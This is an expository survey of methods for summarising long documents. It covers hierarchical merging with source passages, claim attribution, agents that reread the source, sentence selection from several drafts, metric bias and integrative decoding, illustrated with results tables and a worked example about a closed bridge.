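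SliSum seems not to have been replicated in published work or tested on newer models, and some later systems use parts of its method differently. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes a summariser for Bengali whose chunks overlap by three sentences. When two local summaries contain nearly the same sentence, the program deletes one as a duplicate before merging, so the repetition that SliSum would count as support doesn't affect what the summary includes. The system in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) also generates several candidate summaries and can merge or rank them, but its prompts for merging and ranking both include the original text.

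## Showing the model the source again while it merges

SliSum compares local summaries only with each other, so it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. A merging call could catch some of these mistakes if its prompt also included text from the document. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* by adding source passages to each merge in a tree of summaries. Adding the whole source would mean processing the full document in a single pass again, so a program has to choose the passages.

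### Choosing passages and using them

Ou and Lapata tried three ways to choose passages from a chunk. In each case, the chosen text was about as long as the chunk's local summary.

With Extract, a small summarising program called MemSum copies up to 20 sentences from the chunk. Ou and Lapata trained it on 1,000 chunks for each kind of document, using Llama 3.1 70B's summaries of those chunks as the target. The sentences it copies should thus cover much the same content as a summary.

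With Retrieve, the program cuts the chunk into passages of about 100 tokens and searches them by keyword, using the local summary as the query. This should find the passages the summary is about, but any wrong name in the summary also becomes part of the query.

With Cite, the program numbers the passages, and the model adds a passage number after each sentence of its local summary. The program then keeps the k most-cited passages. If several passages tie for the last places, it chooses among them to spread the selection across the chunk. It marks k evenly spaced points, at (2i + 1)/2k of the way through the text for i = 0 to k − 1, and crosses off the point nearest to each passage it has already kept. It then takes the tied passages nearest to the remaining points. For example, if k is 5, the points are at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. If the program has already kept passages near the first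 three, it takes a tied passage at 85 percent before one at 40 percent.

The program can use the chosen passages in two ways. With Replace, it discards the local summaries and merges the passages, treating them as a new, shorter document. With Support, each merging call contains both the summaries and the passages. The prompt tells the model to take the gist from the summaries alone and to use the passages for "proofreading only". The three ways of choosing passages and two ways of using them give six methods, such as Extract-Support and Cite-Replace.

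### One chunk through two levels

Take Extract-Support and the story of Ruth Marsh, the county engineer who asked the council to ban lorries from Harle Bridge. The story is spread over three chunks, and chunk 2 calls her only "Marsh". The first level might produce this:

| Chunk | Local summary | Sentences copied by MemSum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The county engineer, Ruth Marsh, found Harle Bridge safe in January. | Ruth Marsh, the county engineer, inspected Harle Bridge in January and reported that it was safe for all traffic. |
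| 2 | Councillor Marsh proposed a ban on lorries in February but lost the vote by five to four. | In February Marsh asked the council to ban lorries from the bridge. |
| 3 | Inspectors found cracks in two piers in March and closed the bridge. The engineer resigned. | In March inspectors found cracks in two piers and closed the bridge. The engineer resigned, although four councillors had voted for her lorry ban. |

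At this level, nothing corrects "Councillor Marsh" in the summary of chunk 2. The sentence MemSum copied from the chunk doesn't explain who Marsh is either.

At the second level, a single call contains all three summaries and all four copied sentences. The words "her lorry ban" from chunk 3 show that the engineer wanted the ban, and the sentence from chunk 1 gives her name. The model can now write that Ruth Marsh, the county engineer, asked for the ban. In plain merging, it would have had only the summaries, which give no reason to doubt that Marsh was a councillor.

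MemSum then selects again, this time from the four copied sentences, and the program passes its selection up to the next level with the merged summary. MemSum never returns to the chunks, so Support can correct a mistake only if the evidence against it is selected each time. In this example, MemSum didn't copy the sentence in chunk 3 showing that the January inspection had covered only the deck, so the merged summary may still imply that the piers were sound in January.

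### Results on court cases and books

Ou and Lapata tested the methods on 151 US court cases and 194 books published after 2022. Legal experts wrote the reference summaries for the cases, and those for the books came from SuperSummary, a subscription service for plot summaries. The cases averaged 156,000 tokens and the books 133,000, or about 20 and 17 chunks of 8,000 tokens. Ou and Lapata keep the book collection private because of copyright, so other researchers can't repeat the book experiment exactly.

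Llama 3.1 8B and 70B wrote the summaries. Both have context windows of 128,000 tokens, so the single-pass baseline had to use truncated documents, which left out about a sixth of an average court case. The experiment therefore doesn't compare merging with a single pass over the full text.

The table gives the results for the 70B model. AlignScore and SummaC compare a summary with the source, while PRISMA compares it with the reference.

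| Method | Books: AlignScore | Books: SummaC | Books: PRISMA | Cases: AlignScore | Cases: PRISMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, truncated | 57.9 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 77.6 | 41.5 |
| Plain merging | 57.8 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 76.3 | 48.2 |
| Merging with citations | 59.2 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 82.7 | 47.3 |
| Extract-Replace | 59.7 | 41.6 | 23.5 | 79.9 | 42.7 |
| Retrieve-Replace | 66.7 | 44.4 | 25.4 | 80.3 | 43.8 |
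| Cite-Replace | 78.4 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 85.8 | 40.6 |
| Extract-Support | 58.5 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 79.0 | 49.7 |
| Retrieve-Support | 59.3 | 38.7 | 44.3 | 78.8 | 49.8 |
| Cite-Support | 57.0 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 83.9 | 46.8 |

On books, Cite-Replace scored 20.6 points higher than plain merging on AlignScore but 20.4 points lower on PRISMA. All three Replace methods beat plain merging on both input-based metrics for books but scored much lower on PRISMA, and the 8B model showed the same pattern. The losses on PRISMA were smaller for court cases, perhaps because a judgment often states its main points outright, while few sentences in a novel sum up the plot.

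For books, the Support methods did about as well as plain merging on the input-based metrics. Extract-Support, which Ou and Lapata consider the best method, scored 0.7 points higher than plain merging on AlignScore and 1.5 points lower on SummaC. It also scored 3.4 points higher on PRISMA, but only because its summaries included more of the reference's claims (37.9 percent, up from 32.7). The share of the summaries' claims that the reference supported fell from 59.4 to 57.2 percent. Retrieve-Support improved both shares slightly, to 34.9 and 60.6 percent.

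Ou and Lapata conclude that adding context leads to more factual summaries and consistently beats the baselines. A method with added context did come first on nearly every metric, but the best method varied by metric. No method did much better than plain merging on both kinds of metric.

Citations had an effect even without extra source text. In "merging with citations", the model cites its input as it writes but receives no source passages after the first level. This method raised AlignScore on court cases by 6.4 points with the 70B model and 9.1 with the 8B model. Having to name a source for each sentence may keep a model closer to the source's wording. But on books the 70B model gained only 1.4 points, and its SummaC scores fell slightly on both collections.

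### Why copied passages score well and miss the story

AlignScore scores each summary sentence by its best match in the source, so a sentence that rewords a single passage easily gets a high score. But a sentence about how two characters gradually come to trust each other may depend on a dozen scenes, and no single passage fully supports it. The metric therefore favours isolated details over statements about the story as a whole.

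Passages also take up a lot of room. Each merging call could take 8,000 tokens, so the last call in a Replace method contained at most 6 percent of an average book. Summaries of the same length can cover far more events. Ou and Lapata noticed that Replace summaries often dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. When they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens, Retrieve-Replace's PRISMA score on books with the 8B model rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still below the 38.4 that Retrieve-Support had scored with the lower limit.

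Their example is *Things We Hide from the Light*, a romance by Lucy Score. Nash Morgan, a small-town police chief recovering from gunshot wounds, falls in love with Lina Solavita, an insurance investigator who is looking for a stolen Porsche. The Extract-Replace summary leaves out the love affair, the Porsche and Nash's injuries but includes two couples' monthly double date, a three-week cruise and the name of a former homecoming king.

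The same summary states that Nash "posed a significant threat to women everywhere". This probably comes from a joke about how attractive he is, which the model took literally because it no longer had the surrounding scene. The last paragraph then refers to the threats posed by "Duncan Hugo and Nash Morgan", grouping the hero with the gangster he is trying to catch. An automatic checker that compared the first statement with the original joke might well accept the statement.

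### A hand check of one novel

Ou and Lapata split five of the 70B model's summaries of this novel into claims and compared them with the book. They counted a claim as correct only if the book supported every part of it.

| Method | Claims | Correct (%) | Contradicted by the book (%) | Not in the book (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract-Support | 33 | 72.7 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Merging with citations | 20 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
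| Single pass, truncated | 25 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Plain merging | 44 | 59.1 | 27.3 | 13.6 |
| Extract-Replace | 43 | 48.8 | 23.3 | 27.9 |

In the hand check, Extract-Replace had the lowest share of correct claims, although it beat plain merging on both input-based metrics across the whole set of books. PRISMA's ranking of Extract-Replace, plain merging and Extract-Support matches the hand check. Ou and Lapata didn't check a summary by Cite-Replace, so its AlignScore of 78.4 could be due to unusually faithful claims or just to wording unusually close to the book's.

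One novel is very little evidence for ranking the two methods in general. Of the claims made with Extract-Support, 24 of 33 were correct, compared with 26 of 44 for plain merging. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. That estimate treats the claims as independent and ignores how much novels differ.

The two summaries also differ in how much detail they give. The plain-merging summary describes the climax in detail, including Lina's abduction, her call for help through a video game, and Nash's killing of Tate Dilton, the corrupt policeman who shot him. It gets several details wrong. The Extract-Support summary leaves out the whole sequence and never mentions Dilton. Instead, it makes a general statement about the couple: "They face challenges and obstacles, but their connection remains strong." One of its correct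 claims is that their relationship faces tests. Its advantage may therefore come partly from being vague.

The claims also differ in size from method to method. Many of the 20 claims from merging with citations combine two sentences, which gives those claims more ways to fail. The 60 percent for that method would probably be higher if Ou and Lapata had split its summary as finely as the others.

Even with passages for proofreading, Extract-Support made some basic mistakes. According to its summary, Lina is in town to investigate a case about a list of police officers and informants and to find the Porsche. She came only for the car, and the list belongs to another part of the plot.

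People who rated summaries of shorter documents also found problems with extracting sentences first. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), GPT-4.1 picked out key sentences and then used them to help write a summary. People rated these summaries 2.77 out of 5 for completeness and 3.98 for faithfulness, the lowest faithfulness rating of the five systems they judged, which included GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt. An automatic judge gave the same summaries 4.99 for faithfulness.

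Yuan and Zhang also adapted Ou and Lapata's citing prompt for a single call, but other methods had the best average scores. Across 12 methods and models, those with higher BERTScores, which compare summaries with references, tended to have lower AlignScores (r = −0.685). The plain prompt was an exception and did well on both. Yuan and Zhang's documents averaged at most about 6,500 tokens, so the conflict between the two kinds of metric isn't limited to books or merging.

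### Keeping a source for every claim

In Ou and Lapata's Cite methods, the citations serve to choose passages, and the program then removes them. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system called CAMS that keeps the link between each claim and its source until the end. It summarises several news articles about the same events in five steps:

1. A model splits each article into atomic claims and copies out a supporting quotation for each.
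2. A program searches the article for the quotation and discards the claim if it can't find a close match.
3. The program groups claims that state the same fact. It uses an entailment model to confirm each match, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" look very similar to a program that compares meanings.
4. It selects the most useful groups, and a model turns them into sentences, each ending with the labels of the groups it draws on.
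5. A checker compares each sentence with its quotations. The system repairs sentences that fail or deletes them.

The procedure guarantees that every sentence can be traced to a real piece of source text, but that text may not support the sentence. The model can misread a passage, replace a pronoun with the wrong name, or combine claims that differ slightly.

Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First, which selects source passages and writes from them, and with prompting a model once for a summary with citations.

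| | CAMS | Attribute First | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Time for a person to check a claim | 9 s | 14 s | 31 s |

People judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them, and their ranking of the systems agrees with the automatic scores. This is much better evidence than a hand check of one book. A CAMS summary costs about eight times as much as one from a single call, but the time saved in checking can make up for that if someone intends to verify the summary.

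The final check accounts for much of the improvement in AlignScore. Without it, CAMS scored 0.86, barely above Attribute First. But adding the same check to the other two systems improved them only a little and removed a lot of their content. A checker seems more useful when each sentence already has a short quotation attached, because the system can often repair a faulty sentence instead of deleting it.

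CAMS also preserves disagreements between sources more often. A model that merges conflicting accounts tends to keep only one or blend them. In another collection of news stories, CAMS summaries included both sides of 61 percent of the conflicts between articles, compared with 22 percent for Attribute First and 18 percent for the single prompt.

Adding citations after the summary is finished is simpler. For example, *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) includes a prompt for adding numbered evidence to a finished text.

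Guan tested this order in an otherwise identical version of CAMS. Citation precision fell from 84 to 79 percent, and 11 percent of sentences had no citation. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tracks each operation that turns source sentences into summary sentences.

None of this shows that the approach would work for novels. Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, and a true claim about a novel can be just as hard to tie to one passage. For example, there may be no single quotation showing that a father supports his son's ambitions, so a system that discards claims without quotations would tend to lose such claims.

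### Agents that reread the document

An agent is a model that chooses its next action, such as searching a document or opening a page. It can go back to the source when needed, instead of relying on passages a program selected earlier.

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) presents an agent that fills in a checklist of 26 items about a court case, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The agent can search the case documents, read up to 10,000 tokens at a time, and add or correct entries. Each entry must include the exact words that support it, along with the document and location they came from.

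After every action, the program gives the model a new prompt with its current notes, a record of what it has read, and the full results of only its last five actions. The notes serve the same purpose as the running summary in incremental updating, but the model doesn't have to rewrite all of them each time, so an early fact can stay as written until the model finds a reason to change it.

The agent used 36 to 54 percent fewer tokens than methods that read a whole case at once or chunk by chunk, and its results were competitive. Dou and colleagues also found that a checklist filled in chunk by chunk captured more of the relevant facts than leading models' summaries did, with recall 28 points higher on average. Some of that gain must come from the format, since a checklist can hold more than a summary. The researchers designed the agent to evaluate summaries and didn't test whether a model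 would write more faithful ones from the agent's notes.

Other systems return to the source to revise a draft:

- *AgenticSum* (2026) drafts a summary of a patient's records from a shortened version of them, and leaves later agents to find and correct unsupported statements.
- In *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (2026), "expert" and "editor" agents ask simple questions about the article, and a writer agent uses its answers to improve the draft.
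- *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* uses reviewers that compare the draft with the original text. A draft passes only if it has no hallucinations and covers at least 90 percent of the key facts needed to answer a set of quiz questions.

These systems can fix only the errors that their reviewers detect, and even good checkers miss many false claims in summaries of long texts. A reviewer that wrongly rejects a true statement can also make the summary worse.

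*SPD-RAG* (2026), which gives each document its own agent and then merges their findings, adopts Ou and Lapata's idea of replacing intermediate summaries with source text. That version of their method did worse in the hand check, but it may suit SPD-RAG better than it suits a novel, because the answer to a specific question can depend on one passage, while a plot summary has to cover the whole book.

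## Writing several drafts and selecting sentences from them

A reviewer that finds a false sentence has to get it rewritten, and the new version may be wrong too. Another option is to have the model write several versions of the summary at the start and keep the sentences the source supports best. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a system that does this, tested mainly on news.

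### From twelve drafts to a few sentences

The model receives the whole input and writes 12 drafts. They come from beam search, which extends the 12 most probable partial texts at each step instead of only one, so the drafts can be very similar. A program splits them into sentences, removes exact duplicates and gives each remaining sentence two scores:

- coverage, a ROUGE-based measure of how much of its wording the sentence shares with the source
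- support, MiniCheck's estimate of whether the source supports the sentence

The program also scores each pair of sentences for redundancy, based on how similar they are in meaning. It then selects a set of sentences within a fixed limit, three by default. It matches each selected sentence to the source sentence closest in meaning and arranges them in the order of the source. It joins the selected sentences without changing them, so no model can add a false statement at this stage.

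Because the program removes duplicates, a sentence is no more likely to be selected if it appears in several drafts than in one. SliSum's vote requires repetition, but here a fact can enter the summary from a single draft. If each draft had an independent 40 percent chance of including the flooding ford, there would be a 99.8 percent chance that at least one of the 12 included it. The real chance would be lower because the drafts resemble each other, and selection can't recover a fact that is missing from every draft.

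### Selection as an optimisation problem

Let gᵢ be the coverage score of sentence i and mᵢ its support score. The program combines them into a utility, with weights that set how much each one counts:

uᵢ = λ(cov) × gᵢ + λ(fact) × mᵢ

Let zᵢ be 1 if the program selects sentence i and 0 if it doesn't, and let Rᵢⱼ be the redundancy of sentences i and j. The general objective is to maximise

Σᵢ uᵢzᵢ − α Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Rᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

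while selecting at most B sentences. The first sum rewards good sentences, and the second subtracts a penalty for each selected pair that overlaps. The number α sets the size of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues compare three ways to select the set:

- **Greedy selection** takes the sentence with the highest utility, then repeatedly adds the one with the best balance of utility and difference from those already selected. It never goes back on a choice.
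- **Integer programming** uses a solver to search for the best set as a whole. One version replaces each product zᵢzⱼ with a new variable, so that the objective becomes a plain sum. Another version bans any pair whose redundancy exceeds a threshold.
- **The log-determinant method** builds a matrix from the utilities and similarities and looks for a set with a large determinant. For two sentences, the determinant is essentially uᵢ²uⱼ²(1 − Rᵢⱼ²), which is large when both sentences are good and they differ from each other.

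The last method scores a set of sentences differently, but in practice it also adds one sentence at a time, so it can miss the set that would score highest.

Suppose four candidate sentences remain from the drafts about Harle Bridge, and the summary can include only two. The scores are invented, and each sentence's utility is the average of its coverage and support scores.

| | Sentence | Coverage | Support | Utility |
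|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harle Bridge closed in March, and ambulances must use a ford. | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in two piers. | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | Ambulances must use a ford that floods in heavy rain. | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| D | Harle Bridge closed in March because of cracks in eleven piers. | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With α set to 1, the six possible pairs score as follows.

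| Pair | Summed utility | Redundancy | Objective | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| A and D | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| B and C | 1.6 | 0.1 | **1.5** | **0.41** |
| B and D | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| C and D | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Greedy selection starts with A, which has the highest utility, then adds C, the best partner for A. The resulting summary mentions the ford twice and omits the cracks. Integer programming selects B and C, which together cover the closure, its cause and the danger to ambulances. The log-determinant method would also select B and C if it compared every pair, but it too starts with A and ends up with A and C.

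D is false and isn't selected here, but the objective doesn't rule out false sentences. Support is only one part of the utility, so high coverage can compensate for low support. The program also rescales the scores within each pool so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Even if MiniCheck gives every candidate a low score, the highest-scoring one still gets a 1 for support. The log-determinant method also fills its budget if there are enough candidates, even when the last one it adds is poor.

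### Results on news articles

Most of the tests used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of single news articles, and Multi-News, a collection of groups of articles about the same event. Llama 3.1 8B summarised both. BART also summarised the single articles, and PRIMERA, which is designed for several documents at once, summarised the groups. The table compares each model's ordinary summary with the one selected by the log-determinant method. FaithLens is an eight-billion-parameter checker that also outputs a reason for each verdict.

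| Metric | Multi-News, Llama | Multi-News, PRIMERA | CNN/DailyMail, Llama | CNN/DailyMail, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 60.5 → 83.2 | 63.1 → 85.4 | 76.0 → 87.6 | 95.0 → 97.7 |
| AlignScore | 59.0 → 72.6 | 53.3 → 71.3 | 75.1 → 79.6 | 91.6 → 94.6 |
| FactCC | 38.4 → 53.7 | 37.4 → 45.7 | 46.8 → 51.6 | 75.9 → 79.9 |
| FaithLens | 68.5 → 95.1 | 64.5 → 79.7 | 99.1 → 98.9 | 98.0 → 99.6 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.8 → 32.2 | 41.1 → 36.7 | 39.0 → 26.4 | 44.1 → 39.2 |
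| BERTScore | 85.4 → 83.6 | 86.9 → 84.5 | 87.7 → 85.1 | 88.2 → 87.2 |

Nearly every input-based score rose, with the largest gains on Multi-News, but both reference-based scores fell in every case. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between support from the source and overlap with a reference. For Llama on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of consecutive words, fell by about two thirds, from 14.8 to 5.2. Some loss of overlap is harmless, but a drop this large suggests that the selected sentences often covered different content from the reference.

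The choice of selection method mattered much less than selection itself. With Llama on Multi-News, all three methods scored between 83.0 and 83.3 on MiniCheck and between 72.4 and 72.6 on AlignScore. The methods differed a little more with PRIMERA, where greedy selection scored 1.5 points lower on MiniCheck but 2.2 points higher on ROUGE-1 than the log-determinant method. Cases like the one with sentences A, B and C either are uncommon or have little effect on these scores.

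Length could explain some of the gains, because a shorter summary has fewer chances to go wrong. The length of the summaries in the main results is also unclear. The stated budget is three sentences, but BART's faithfulness scores are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for four sentences, and PRIMERA's scores don't match those for any budget from two to five. A separate experiment is more informative because it gave PRIMERA's ordinary and selected summaries the same budget of three sentences. They averaged 75 and 72 words, and selection still raised AlignScore from 47.7 to 77.7. The share of summaries in which FaithLens accepted every sentence rose from 76 to 94 percent.

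Wang and colleagues also report that more drafts help, but their comparison of 4, 8 and 12 drafts is weaker evidence than it looks. The scores for four drafts are the same as those for ordinary summaries without selection, apart from small differences for PRIMERA. The remaining evidence is the step from 8 to 12 drafts, which raised MiniCheck scores by 0.1 points for BART and by 2 to 5 points in the other cases.

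### What people thought of the summaries

Twenty undergraduates compared ordinary and selected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. BART wrote half of the summaries and Llama wrote the other half. The students had the article and the reference summary but didn't know which system had produced which summary. They preferred the selected summary in 61 cases and the ordinary one in 26, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. In the other 13 cases, they found the two equal or weren't sure.

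| Quality | Selected | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 4.47 | 4.03 |
| Relevance | 4.34 | 3.71 |
| Clarity | 4.38 | 3.61 |
| Conciseness | 4.22 | 3.33 |
| Coherence | 4.36 | 4.42 |

These ratings are better evidence than any of the automatic scores, but they have limits. Only one student judged each pair, and giving a general rating for consistency is much easier than checking every claim. The ratings may also partly reflect an overall impression. In the experiment with equal budgets, BART's selected summaries were longer than its ordinary ones, so their large advantage in conciseness is surprising. Nobody rated summaries from Multi-News, where the automatic gains were largest.

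The loss in coherence is tiny, but an example in the paper shows how it can happen. In the article being summarized, British intelligence had intercepted confidential conversations between Sami al-Saadi, a Libyan dissident, and his lawyers. The selected summary first mentions "a dissident" and later reports a claim by Sami al-Saadi without explaining that they are the same person. It also twice mentions the order to destroy the intercepted material, despite the penalty for redundancy.

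The last sentence isn't quite faithful either. According to the article as the paper presents it, al-Saadi claimed that Britain was involved in his kidnapping and return to Libya, where he said the regime tortured him. In the selected summary, he claims that Britain was involved in the torture as well. The summary still scored 95.8 out of 100 on MiniCheck, slightly higher than the ordinary one.

### The same checker selects and grades

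The method selects sentences by their MiniCheck support scores, according to an appendix to the paper. MiniCheck is also one of the metrics used to grade the finished summaries, so some of the rise from 60.5 to 83.2 is a direct result of selecting for it.

Suppose a model writes 12 equally faithful versions of a sentence, and a checker has a 60 percent chance of accepting each one for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If these verdicts are independent, the checker will accept at least one version more than 99.99 percent of the time. A program that selects an accepted version therefore raises the acceptance rate from 60 percent to almost 100 percent without making the summary any more faithful.

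AlignScore is a better test because it wasn't used to select sentences, but it may not be independent of the checker that was. *MiniCheck* describes several versions of that checker, one of which is AlignScore's model trained further on 14,000 examples. Wang and colleagues don't state which version they used. Like AlignScore, the other versions split the source into chunks and keep the highest score. A sentence that misleads one of these checkers could easily mislead the other.

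Researchers have studied this problem more closely in machine translation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 translations of each text and used an automatic metric to select the best. Selecting with a metric called MetricX lowered the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, another metric based on a language model, from 82.3 to 85.5. But a character-based score of overlap with human translations fell from 57.2 to 50.3, and people rated translations selected by a single metric no better than ordinary ones.

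*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the problem metric interference. It argues that grading translations with a different metric doesn't solve it, because most translation metrics have similar designs and training data. Kovacs and colleagues had more success when they ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and took the one with the best average rank. People rated the translations selected with one combination of metrics significantly better than ordinary translations.

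The summaries show the same pattern, with scores from related checkers rising while overlap falls. Here, however, people preferred the selected summaries, so at least some of the improvement is real. FaithLens gives mixed support. Its scores rise sharply on Multi-News but don't improve for Llama on CNN/DailyMail, where MiniCheck scores rise by almost 12 points. FaithLens had already accepted 99 percent of those summaries, so its score had almost no room to rise.

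Selection may also favour sentences copied from the article. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier research in which gains in faithfulness scores often came from copying. This system's coverage score also encourages copying, because it rewards words shared with the source. If copied sentences account for most of the system's gain, a program could achieve it with less computation by extracting sentences directly. Measuring how many phrases the ordinary and selected summaries share with the article would help to show how much of the gain comes from copying.

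Selecting sentences by score may also favor empty ones. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that adding accurate but irrelevant sentences from the source to a false summary could raise its score as much as correcting the error. Most of the metrics they tested also gave inflated scores to stock phrases with no content. A program that picks the highest scores from dozens of candidates is more likely to be affected by these flaws than one that scores a single summary. The coverage score gives some protection, since an empty sentence shares little with the article.

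### Choosing one whole draft

Selecting one complete draft is simpler and keeps the connections between sentences, but it works only if at least one draft is good throughout.

Suppose each sentence has a 90 percent chance of being faithful, independently of the others, and a perfect checker can identify any completely faithful draft. With four sentences per draft, 66 percent of drafts are completely faithful, so a set of 12 will almost certainly include one. With 40 sentences, only 1.5 percent are, and the chance that a set of 12 includes one is about 16 percent. Selecting individual sentences avoids this problem because the faithful ones can come from different drafts.

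Wang and colleagues' comparison includes SummaReranker, which selects whole drafts. On Multi-News, it scored 44.6 on ROUGE-1, well above PRIMERA's 41.1, but 51.9 on AlignScore, slightly below PRIMERA's 53.3. SummaReranker was trained to select for quality measures such as overlap with a reference, so this result doesn't show that selecting whole drafts is a bad choice. A fair test would use MiniCheck to select the best whole draft from the same 12 drafts and compare it with the best set of sentences.

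### Voting on each word as the model writes

Both methods wait until the drafts are complete. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, instead use the drafts to guide a new text while the model writes it. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes k answers to the same prompt.
2. The program builds k new inputs. Each contains the prompt, one of the answers, and the prompt again with an instruction to answer once more.
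3. The model processes all the inputs in parallel and gives a probability to every possible next token for each one.
4. The program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, selects the token with the highest total and appends it to every input. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the text is complete.

If rⱼ is one of the earlier answers and x is the prompt, the next token is the y that maximises

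Σⱼ log p(y | text so far, x, rⱼ, x)

Suppose three drafts describe the bridge, two with two cracked piers and one with eleven. When the new text reaches "cracks in", the model might assign "two" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 across the three inputs, and "eleven" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.128 for "two" and 0.007 for "eleven", so the new text uses "two". Unlike SliSum, the method doesn't need to decide which sentences in different drafts are about the same event.

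Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six models with seven to nine billion parameters. On LongFact, a benchmark that asks for long descriptions of people, places and other subjects, the method raised a combined score for accuracy and number of facts by 1.6 to 8.5 points. The share of facts that were true rose by at most 2.2 points, so most of the improvement came from including more true facts.

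The same experiments tested two ways to select a whole draft. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model picks the most consistent draft. In the other, a program scores each draft by how well the other drafts support its facts. On LongFact, neither method raised the combined score by more than 1.7 points for any model, and both lowered it for some. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that models asked to compare several drafts tended to select the first one in the prompt.

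Integrative Decoding produces one continuous text, so it avoids awkward joins between sentences from different drafts. GPT-4 Turbo compared short answers written with and without the method and judged 73 to 83 percent of the pairs equally coherent.

The tests involved answering from memory, though, not summarising a document. Like SliSum's vote, the method is unlikely to remove a false claim that most drafts share, although a model writing a summary would at least have the source at every step. But the prompt appears twice in each input, so the council's report would take up about 32,000 tokens per input, or more than half a million across 16 drafts. The report could be included only once, but that version of the method would need its own test. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies often restrict.

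### What long documents would require

The texts in these summarising experiments were much shorter than books, which average roughly 90,000 words in *FABLES*. In *MiniCheck*'s test data, CNN articles average about 560 words. Interviews and council meetings from TofuEval, a collection that Wang and colleagues also used, average about 920. The Multi-News inputs in Wan and colleagues' study of position averaged about 4,900. The summaries were also short, at only a few sentences each.

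Checking would have to change first. The most accurate version in *MiniCheck* splits a source into chunks of about 500 words and accepts a claim if any chunk supports it. The council's report would have 24 chunks and an average novel about 180. If each chunk gave the checker a 0.5 percent chance of accepting a false claim, it would accept that claim 11 percent of the time for the report and 59 percent for the novel. One remedy would be to record which part of the book each summary sentence came from and check it only against that part. Sentences about the whole plot would still need a checker that can process the entire book.

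Many sentences also depend on their neighbours. *MiniCheck* reports that when GPT-4 was asked to rewrite sentences so that they made sense alone, it changed a third of those from TofuEval. A reader can often work out who "he" is in a three-sentence summary, but this is harder in a 40-sentence summary of a novel assembled from 12 drafts, where the program might leave out the sentence that introduces a character or put a sentence about someone else just before "he". The model could rewrite each candidate sentence with full names before MiniCheck scores it, so that the checker could also catch wrong names.

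The search would be harder but probably manageable. Twelve drafts of four sentences give at most 48 candidates and 17,296 ways to choose three. Twelve drafts of 40 sentences give up to 480 candidates and more than 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 40. An integer-programming solver doesn't have to try them all, but it could still take a long time. Greedy selection would remain fast, and it did nearly as well on news.

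A book summary would also need a rule about which parts of the book its sentences cover. With only an overall length limit, the program could fill the summary with sentences about chapters that are easy to check and leave out the rest of the plot. Integer programming can prevent this by requiring at least one sentence about each part of the book. However, if all the drafts misdescribe the same part, this rule forces a false sentence into the summary.

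## Whether current models still need several passes, and what the passes cost

Selecting sentences from a dozen drafts of a book summary would take many extra steps. Many of them may be unnecessary now that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can take in a whole novel in one call, though a model may not make good use of everything in its context window. The best way to find out whether the extra steps still help is to have one model summarise the same documents both in one call and in several passes.

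### One pass and several on the same documents

The comparisons so far have had mixed results. Wan and colleagues found that merging and updating made GPT-4o's short summaries less faithful, mostly with inputs of under 6,000 words. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, merging stopped Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries from getting worse towards the end.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) reports mixed results from older models. Cutting long documents into chunks raised ROUGE-1 for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, but left it about the same or slightly lower for Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The Llama 2 models all have the same small context window, so window size can't be the only thing that determines whether chunking helps.

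Xu and colleagues have a theory of when splitting a document into chunks should work better than reading it in a single pass. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the share of the ideal score that a system keeps. They assume that the loss from a single pass grows faster than in proportion to the document's length, and that the loss from each chunk never exceeds some fixed amount. Under these assumptions, chunking must lose less than a single pass once the document is long enough, even if the model reading the chunks is weaker.

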